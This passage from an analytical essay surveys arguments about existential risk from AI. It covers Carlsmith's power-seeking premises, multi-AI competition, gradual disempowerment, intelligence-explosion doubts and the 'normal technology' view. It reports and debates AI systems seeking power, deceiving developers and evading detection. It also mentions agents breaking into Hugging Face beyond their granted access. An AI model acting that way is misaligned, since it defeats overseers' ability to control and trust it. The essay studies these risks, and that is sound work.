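On the second premise, Carlsmith leaves a 20% chance that planning and strategic awareness are not very useful, perhaps because collections of specialised tools can do the same work. He is least sure about the third. Training against visible power-seeking may do much to prevent it, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment. But a system that passes its tests can still behave badly in untested situations.

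Developers might also deploy a system they had doubts about. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans, which would design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment. Even if people suspected that the chimpanzees would seize power given the chance, somebody would still use them during a pandemic or if a rival were using its own.

The fourth premise involves $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent damage on that scale, though Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination. The fifth premise covers the very large step from such damage to the loss of human control. He considers the sixth nearly certain, but allows that the future such systems created might not be so bad.

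He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises, and he warns against taking the number too seriously. His total was about 1% with low guesses for the premises and about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to assess the same argument, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They gave the whole argument a probability of 1%. Their figures for the last three premises were 25%, 5% and 40%, all far below his. Those three alone multiply to 0.5%, so the 1% cannot be the product of their answers to all six premises. They disagree with Carlsmith most on the fifth premise. Replacing his 40% with their 5% would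 lower his total from 5.1% to about 0.6%.

### How the total changes with capability

The first premise contains the assumption about capability. If its probability is lowered from 65% to 30% and Carlsmith's other figures are kept, the total is 2.4%. At 10% the total is 0.8%, and at 100% it is 7.9%. Carlsmith thinks that going below 10% would be "weirdly confident".

Being certain about capability raises the estimate to at most 8%, though enough doubt about it can bring the estimate arbitrarily close to zero. Anyone who accepts this argument and puts the risk at 30% or more must disagree with Carlsmith about something else, such as how hard alignment is or how well people would respond to failures. Assigning 90% to each of the third, fourth and fifth premises and keeping his figures for the rest gives a total of 36%. His own revision to more than 10% is also too large to come from the first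 premise alone, unless he was adding more for scenarios outside the argument.

The first premise only requires AI to reach a threshold, though, and the risk also depends on how far AI exceeds it. Carlsmith notes that a system could outperform the best individual workers but still lose to the best human organisations equipped with good technology, including AI systems that behave as intended. A far more capable system might defeat them. Someone who expects AI to become that capable will therefore probably assign a higher probability to the fifth premise as well as the first. Raising the first to 90% and the fifth to 80% gives an overall estimate of 14%.

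### Whether the systems would check one another

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that many AI systems of comparable power might hold each other back. Their goals may conflict, so their effects may partly cancel out, and an AI with strong rivals might deal with them before attacking humans. On this account, complete extermination is far less likely with many AIs than with one, and people might even regain some of their power.

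That is some comfort about extinction but much less about disempowerment. In the same paper's worst case, AIs rule the world, keep people as slaves while the people are useful, and eliminate those who get in the way. Carlsmith compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to them even though humans compete fiercely with each other and no single person or institution rules the world.

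Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening AI scenarios. If one company or government tried to dominate the world with its AI, the others could use theirs to resist. He does not think this helps if the AIs have goals different from ours and are willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on how the total number and resources of the AIs compare with those of humans.

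It is hard to say whether these systems would work together. Copies of one system could probably coordinate much better than groups of people do. Systems from different developers might also be misaligned for the same reason, since the developers could all be using the same ineffective alignment method. But misaligned systems can have different goals from each other, which would give them something to fight over. They might still agree to divide up what humans own, much as European powers partitioned most of Africa despite their bitter rivalries.

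A balance of power among AI systems would protect people only if some powerful systems acted in their interests. Carlsmith expects a world with APS systems to have much better defences against misbehaving AI than the world of 2021, including some run by aligned AI. But if aligned systems are slower or more expensive than risky ones, the people who use them will be at a disadvantage. Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless.

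More cooperation between AIs is not always safer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes situations where people want AI agents to cooperate from those where people want them to compete. For example, two countries' automated weapons should cooperate well enough to avoid a war, but a company that uses one AI to monitor another for misbehaviour does not want the two to cooperate.

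*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) grants that decentralisation alone does not guarantee a good balance among AI systems. It also argues that we can't count on the market to weed out uncooperative AI, because selection produces cooperation only under conditions that AI deployment does not meet. It is more hopeful about governance, since humans have long experience of governing many actors at once, and reputation systems and coordination protocols could help govern AIs in a similar way.

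### Harm from competition

People could also die as bystanders while AI systems compete with each other. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, software becomes good enough to manage companies, and firms that leave decisions to people fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, until their network, which Critch calls the production web, can operate without anyone outside it.

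For a while people are delighted, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The low prices also make it hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

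Critch tells the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks fall behind or automate themselves, but the ending is always the same. The story illustrates what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one whose outcome does not depend much on who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who leads. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, so correcting one AI system or shutting down one company might change nothing.

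If a company's AI really served its shareholders, it presumably wouldn't maximise production until they were dead. This suggests that Critch's story is at least partly about ordinary misalignment inside each company, and Critch does describe the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training. But competition could make matters worse even if some of the systems were well aligned, because a company that puts everything into growth may outgrow one that spends part of its resources on human welfare. How much worse would depend on whether laws and taxes could still restrain the fastest-growing companies.

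### Time to notice and correct problems

Near-human systems should be easier to stop than a superintelligence, and people could learn from their failures. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, argues that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and would hopefully stop building systems that kept failing.

Carlsmith expects "warning shots", in which fairly weak systems lie, break out of contained environments or gain access they shouldn't have. (The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks like one.) People could respond with recalls, new laws or international agreements. They have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States, and human cloning has not spread.

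But he gives three reasons not to rely on warnings. First, people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. Second, more capable systems will be better at judging which attempts would get them caught, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Third, some developers may carry on regardless. Climate change is still getting worse, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about climate change in the 1980s.

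Karnofsky makes a similar point about civil wars and revolutions. Some signs usually appear beforehand, but people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

The reply depends on near-human systems having rather good judgement. Human conspirators often misjudge their chances, and with several hundred million AIs, there would be many opportunities for some to act too soon. That should produce plenty of warnings, at least while the systems are only about as clever as we are. It is much less certain that people would act on them. Carlsmith thinks that even after AI systems have done a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power, humanity has a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment.

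### What holders of this view recommend

Carlsmith's report does not compare interventions, but he says an adequate response would probably have to deal with at least one of the underlying causes: the difficulty of alignment, the strong incentives to use risky systems, and the number of actors able to take the risk. Christiano expects his scenarios to occur if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. He also mentions a large-scale effort to depend less on machines that might all fail together, though he says it could be very expensive.

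Partial safeguards matter much more on this view than on Yudkowsky and Soares's, because people could survive some failures. Better computer security could stop a system that hacks about as well as a skilled person, even though it might not stop a superintelligence. Karnofsky now sees a great deal of useful practical work to do. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he listed 39 technical and non-technical projects he would like to see, many with clear goals.

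Critch thinks making each AI system care about human survival is valuable but probably not enough. He also wants to reduce the competitive pressure on companies to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for them to deal with each other. He says more work is needed to establish what level would be tolerable in any particular industry.

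## Gradual loss of human influence without a takeover

People could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to take it. Companies, governments and individuals might hand work and decisions to AI because it was better or cheaper, until humans had little say in how society worked. Critch's production web is a similar scenario, except that its automated companies have objectives incompatible with human survival, which a gradual loss of influence does not require.

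*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* gives the best-known version of the argument. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues first released it in January 2025 and presented it at a machine-learning conference later that year.

### Why institutions serve people

People have some explicit control over economies, states and cultures, since they can vote and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions have stayed reasonably well aligned with human interests only because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to write songs and listen to them. An institution that treats people too badly loses what it needs from them, so it has a reason to look after them even if nobody in charge cares.

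AI would weaken human influence by outcompeting people in labour, decision-making, art and companionship. Companies that replaced their workers with AI would cut costs and take business from companies that refused. The replaced workers would lose their wages and therefore most of their influence as consumers.

A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to rentier states, which live mainly off oil instead of their citizens' work. The comparison is useful, but the paper is wrong to suggest that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf governments share a good deal of oil money with their citizens but give them little political power, which arguably illustrates disempowerment better than poverty would. Norway was a democracy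 before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so we can't infer from Norway what would happen if a state needed neither from its citizens.

In culture, AI could produce most of what people read and watch, and many of the companions they talk to. Competition for attention rewards whatever holds an audience, whether or not it is good for them. Because culture shapes what people want, they might come to approve of handing over more control to AI.

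### How the three declines reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may struggle to use one kind of influence to protect another. If voters who had lost their jobs demanded laws to protect human work, for example, companies profiting from automation would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion, which would help them automate more. Governments could also use AI to influence what citizens believe, making it harder for people to organise.

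These connections can also work in people's favour. Citizens with money and a free press can defend their political rights, and use those rights to protect their money. So we still need to explain why a society that starts in fairly good shape would begin to decline. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the decline to competition, because anyone who keeps people in roles where they are slower or more expensive than AI risks losing to someone who doesn't. Their argument is weaker if laws or international agreements can limit that competition.

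*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how humans might lose influence inside a government. Once AI systems allocate resources, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so officials delegate more. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the results. Each decision to delegate may be sensible on its own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority, so nobody can consider all these decisions together and reject their combined effect.

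### What AI would need to be able to do

The argument requires AI that can replace people broadly and cheaply, but not superintelligence or systems that plan together against humans. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents, so there may be no single system to blame.

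This still assumes a high level of AI capability. If the economy needs people for even a few essential jobs, those people can refuse to do them. Cost matters too, because a hospital will not replace its nurses with machines that do the same work at twice the price. The AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to take over every occupation by 2098. Someone who accepts that estimate should expect people to keep some economic leverage for most of this century. But people's influence could start to decline long before AI had replaced everyone.

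Some people who are very worried about this scenario assume more capable AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers learn to align AI with its users, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. But he assumes that AI will become superintelligent, so his pessimism might not apply if AI stayed near human level.

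### Why obedient AI may not be enough

Suppose that every AI system does what its owner asks. A factory owner gets lower costs, a minister gets faster decisions and a media company gets a larger audience. Together, these changes could produce a society that has no need of people, even though nobody asked for one. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, agrees in *Gradual disempowerment* that the danger could remain even if efforts to stop AI from seeking power succeeded, though it notes that people disagree about how serious the danger is.

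Progress on alignment lowers the risk of gradual disempowerment much less than it lowers the risk of takeover. It could even raise the risk of gradual disempowerment, because people would delegate more to systems they trusted. A forecaster might give a 60% chance to broad, cheap automation this century, a 50% chance that people would then lose most of their influence, and a 40% chance that the loss would be permanent. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of permanent disempowerment, even if she is confident that AI will always follow instructions.

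Tom Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misalignment after all or describe some humans gaining power over others. If AI really did what people wanted, the people in charge could presumably use it to stay in charge.

Part of this disagreement is about whom the AI obeys. An AI loyal to a ministry as an institution might protect the ministry's budget and powers at the expense of the minister and the public, while an AI loyal to the minister would keep her in control but might give her far too much power over everyone else. Davidson could fairly call the first AI misaligned and the second a tool for concentrating human power. Most people might lose their influence either way, so his objection is partly about which problem we should try to solve.

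### Decisive and accumulative risk

Gradual harm could also end in a collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

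Her main scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments constantly watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival American and Chinese blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't cooperate because they are dealing with crises at home. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

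Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both describe damage from many AI systems rather than one very powerful system. In gradual disempowerment, institutions may work extremely well without serving people, while in Kasirzadeh's scenario they become fragile and break down. Her scenario also includes deliberate attacks and needs an event to trigger the collapse. It probably requires less capable AI than gradual disempowerment does, since a system can spread propaganda or help attack a power grid without being able to replace most workers.

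Kasirzadeh also wants to connect people who worry about existential risk with people who worry about AI's ethical harms, since the two groups often don't engage with each other's arguments. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has said that his worries about existential risk differ from the ethical concerns of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. If Kasirzadeh is right, harms such as surveillance and misinformation could be early steps towards an existential catastrophe.

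Her hardest claim to support is that society would never recover. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but economies recovered from it, so it is not evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

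### Whether people would resist

People will own the AI systems, at least at first, and citizens of democracies will still have votes. Someone who lost her job to AI could live on dividends, or on benefits funded by taxes on AI companies. But she would be relying heavily on the state to protect her property or keep paying her. If that income stopped and she couldn't find work, she would have nothing to live on, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage.

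Formal ownership can also outlast real control. British tax officials work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how much tax they collect or how the government spends it. The history of the monarchy supports the gradual account less well, though, because the crown lost a good deal of its power through open conflict, in which Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

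In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a broader case for expecting conflict. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for treating technology as the main cause of social change and people as onlookers. He says feedback in their scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas in practice people often push back. English textile workers known as Luddites rose up against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Swing rioters targeted threshing machines in 1830–1834. Opponents of AI have already gone on strike and on hunger strike, and have tried to spoil companies' training data.

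Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union's employment protections and welfare systems may soften job losses, while the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. He expects some people to become attached to AI and defend it, and others to resent it for limiting their freedom, which could make the two groups political enemies.

His term "social singularity" refers to a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI rather than by the AI itself. If enough people believe that AI is about to displace them, they may restrict it before it can. A forecast of gradual disempowerment could then help prevent that disempowerment.

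Some of this criticism is unfair to Kasirzadeh. She allows for local recoveries, and her scenario includes protests and riots, although they add to the chaos. The criticism applies better to Kulveit and colleagues, who, according to Jedlička, discuss conflict only briefly and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution.

Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist new technology, but not that resistance works. He says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes also depend on employers needing the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. If they are right, resistance would have to succeed while people still had some leverage. The workers now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

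Competition is also a possible answer to the point about different regions, since Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who give in to the pressure to automate will displace those who resist. This may be true of companies in one market, but it is less clear for countries, because a rich country could accept slower growth for a long time if its neighbours did not gain a dangerous military advantage.

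Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He gives no probabilities. His argument is a good reason to think a smooth, worldwide decline is less likely, but it does not necessarily reduce the total risk, because some of the alternatives are violent.

### AI advisers and the chance to reverse course

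AI could also help people protect their influence. A loyal AI adviser could warn its user that a proposed law would weaken her rights, and help her find others who want to stop it. This would be much better than trying to follow every political and economic change alone. But good information does not guarantee cooperation, as the slow response to climate change shows.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) warns that relying on an adviser can shift control away from the user. An AI that can only talk has more effect on the world as its user stops checking its advice, and its answers influence how soon that happens. A company's tests before launch might show that no single answer could do much harm, but they would not show how much the user would later depend on the system. Depending on good advice is not always bad, as when patients rely on doctors. The danger is that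 people may no longer be able to tell when the advice has stopped serving them.

Davidson suggests leaving work on gradual disempowerment until the problem emerges. An AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late to stop, but he thinks a slower loss of influence would give people time to understand the problem, and they could use powerful AI to help solve it.

Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegating authority need not lead to permanent disempowerment, because people may retain effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. This is persuasive if people keep the ability to reverse their decisions, but the legal right to switch a system off is not enough. A hospital that had dismissed its doctors could switch off its AI, but it could not then treat its patients. It might be able to train new doctors over ten years if anyone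 still knew how to teach them. Reversing course would therefore become slower and more expensive long before it became impossible, and people might put it off for that reason.

### Whether permanent disempowerment is existential

Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction. People need a lot of resources to live well, and institutions that no longer needed people might use those resources for something else. But extinction does not follow from disempowerment alone. In a much larger economy, supporting everyone might take only a small share of total output, so even weak laws or a little goodwill could be enough to keep people alive. It is unclear whether such protections would survive the competition that had removed people's influence.

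If people survived, the case for calling the outcome existential would depend on the value of deciding our own future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape its future. People who lost that capacity might be safe and rich, but they could not choose a different kind of society if they wanted one. Sienicki and Sienicki count such a loss as existential if it is permanent.

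Davidson warns that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because AI systems that were wiser than us and cared about the right things might achieve more of humanity's potential than we would. Most people have also never had much influence over the course of civilisation, so they may have little control to lose.

This is a good reason not to treat every transfer of control to AI as a catastrophe. But the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe is very different from handing control to systems that share our values and keeping a way to take it back. In their scenario, people never deliberately choose to give up control, and the institutions that gain it have little incentive to protect human welfare.

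The wording of a definition can also change an estimate. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in total. Taken literally, this would exclude a gradual decline, however badly it ended. Under Ord's wording, the forecaster who gives a 12% chance to permanent disempowerment would have to leave that 12% out of her P(doom).

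### What holders of this view recommend

Kulveit and colleagues call for both technical research and governance to protect human influence across society, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours also finds it unclear what anyone could do, and wants more people to work on clarifying the problem. A proposed Gradual Disempowerment Index would track how much agency people are losing.

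AI companies' tests of their models are a poor guide to this risk. According to Chin, they typically check for the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and for signs of a sudden loss of control. A system could pass all of them and still replace millions of workers. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could spread between banks. She would combine this with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

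A token tax is a tax on AI use, measured in the small units of text that models process. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to introduce one before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could slow automation and pay for benefits, but it would also make governments more dependent on money from AI. That raises the same concern as rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens. Citizens would probably need a right to the money that later governments could not easily remove.

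The case for acting early conflicts with Davidson's advice to wait. Waiting makes sense if people will still have enough votes, property and loyal AI to defend themselves later, since they will understand the problem better by then. But if their bargaining power falls as AI takes over their work, they will find it easier to pass protective laws early, while employers and governments still need them.

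## Limited or slowly spreading AI and a small existential risk

People who think AI poses little existential risk give different reasons. Some expect AI to stop well short of superintelligence unless researchers find a new approach. Some doubt that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond the human level. Others expect very capable AI, but think people will adopt it slowly and keep control of it. Some also argue more generally that a long chain of theoretical reasoning should not convince us that something unprecedented is about to happen.

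New evidence can weaken one of these views without weakening another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) distinguishes people who see AI as largely a "mirage" from people who see it as a powerful but manageable technology. Rapid progress is evidence against the first view, but people who hold the second already expect it.

### AI that needs a new approach

Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both think that today's dominant method, in which large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, is not enough for general intelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes a 2023 paper in which LeCun and Jacob Browning claimed that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if trained "until the heat death of the universe". LeCun and Browning want AI to learn about the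 world directly, while Marcus wants a return to symbolic reasoning, in which programs apply explicit rules.

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Their concerns included weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and coping with situations unlike the training data.

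If they are right, the near-term risk is lower, but the risk by 2100 depends on how long it takes to find the missing ideas. LeCun said in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades".

Claims that progress had already stalled have not held up well. In July 2025, Brookings saw no sign of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023, and "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician. In May 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They were unimpressed, because the prompt ran to thousands of lines and Google had not released the code. But they accepted that there was "mounting evidence" of agents working on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

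The evidence on AI research is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay list, *At a glance*, includes one from August titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Agents now seem able to do much of a technician's work, but not yet all of a researcher's.

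In September 2026, LeCun still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote the same month, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that superintelligence is many technical innovations away, if it is possible at all. By contrast, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, has declared that "Superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. He was implicitly reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help.

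LeCun could still be right that current AI systems lack something important. But companies now also train models by trial and error on tasks, so a claim about systems trained on language alone no longer applies to the systems that people worry about.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

AI might find the missing ideas itself by helping to design its successors. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this would quickly produce superintelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but questions whether its intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to become hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours.

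Ordinary exponential growth would be too slow for the scenarios Bostrom describes. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. In Bostrom's model, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

In the model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving AI divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further improvement takes. Suppose the AI does the work, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to *I* and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. So Bostrom's explosion requires improvements to get easier as AI gets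 smarter.

Thorstad thinks improvements usually get harder because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law, which says the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put in enough extra money and labour to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Bostrom cites Moore's law as evidence that recalcitrance falls, but he assumes research effort stayed roughly constant.

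Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build however clever the designer is.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors in the best chips increased by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

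Chess ratings are logarithmic, which weakens the chess example. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad also says that nobody has offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate now is METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete, which *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found had doubled every 89 days since 2024. But spending on AI was also rising steeply, so this trend does not show that improvements are getting easier.

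His argument is strongest against growth that continues through many rounds of self-improvement. He concedes that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Such research might be enough to produce dangerous AI if Karnofsky and Carlsmith are right that AI need not be far above human level to pose a threat.

Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind face three difficulties. First, slower progress gives rival developers and the public more time to respond, which makes it harder for one system to dominate. Second, hacking, money and political influence may not be enough to destroy humanity, since even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. Third, if the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. The first difficulty hardly affects Carlsmith's argument,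 which does not assume a single dominant system, and the third matters less if such AI could arrive within a few years. The second is a serious problem for anyone who predicts extinction from near-human AI. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad says he would rather we worked on present problems such as poverty, disease and authoritarianism.

### Methods, applications and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk is small even if AI capability keeps growing quickly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge.

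They separate progress in methods, such as language models, from progress in applications, the products people build with those methods. Adoption comes later still, when people and organisations change how they work. A new method may appear suddenly, but there are limits to how fast people can build applications and adopt them.

Safety is one limit on how quickly AI spreads. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in its own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for warning a doctor who has already started treatment. Learning can also be slow where mistakes can do serious harm, which is why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

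Organisations are also slow to change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Record test scores therefore do not refute this view, and a disappointing model does not support it, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). Rapid adoption in work where mistakes matter would be better evidence against their view. They say that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used those models on any given day.

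The journalist Derek Thompson reached a similar conclusion about the economy in 2026. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. The unreliability of AI agents may be part of the reason. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. None of this rules out faster adoption later.

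More importantly, AI can do harm before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while doing a job for a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded part of this point two months earlier in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to Thompson, where they noted that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but Narayanan and Kapoor need a different argument for safety.

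### Intelligence and power

That argument rests on the difference between intelligence and power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically much like our distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let us alter the planet's climate. They see AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use AI rather than with unaided people. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

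Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably increase indefinitely, but they would limit the power that AI systems get. This is meant to address the usual worry that capable systems will gain power and people will then lose control of them. Companies could give each system only the access it needs, audit it, cut it off automatically when something goes wrong, and use simpler, more reliable AI to watch it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide says that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many people who expect superintelligence concentrate instead on giving it safe goals, because they doubt that anyone could stop it gaining power.

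They expect markets and regulators to encourage this. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety record and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that neither markets nor regulators worked as well for social media, partly because it is hard to prove what harm a particular product has done. They also leave out military AI, which is a large gap in a case for low existential risk. A government at war has strong reasons to give AI more power than it would in peacetime.

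On misalignment, "AI as Normal Technology" argues that a dangerously literal system would fail long before anyone trusted it with much. If a robot broke traffic laws or stole because it was told to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but the paper calls deception "a mere engineering problem" and predicts that AI will help detect it. Deception is its main point of disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a superintelligence would defeat any test. The Hugging Face agents gained access that nobody had given them, so limiting a system's permissions is not always enough to limit its power.

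Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objects that there is no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that biology does not fix human ability, because people can keep improving their data, training and tools.

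The prediction about persuasion is narrow. An AI that raised more for charity than professional fundraisers would not refute it, because people often give willingly. But AI might gain power without persuading anyone to harm themselves. In Karnofsky's scenario, it could pay people to rent servers for it.

### Resilience or restricted access

Nonproliferation policies limit who can get powerful AI, for example through licences, controls on chip exports or bans on publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think restrictions would soon fail because the main techniques are widely known and competitors can catch up within months. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent. A society that relied on restrictions would have little other protection if someone leaked the weights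 of a powerful model.

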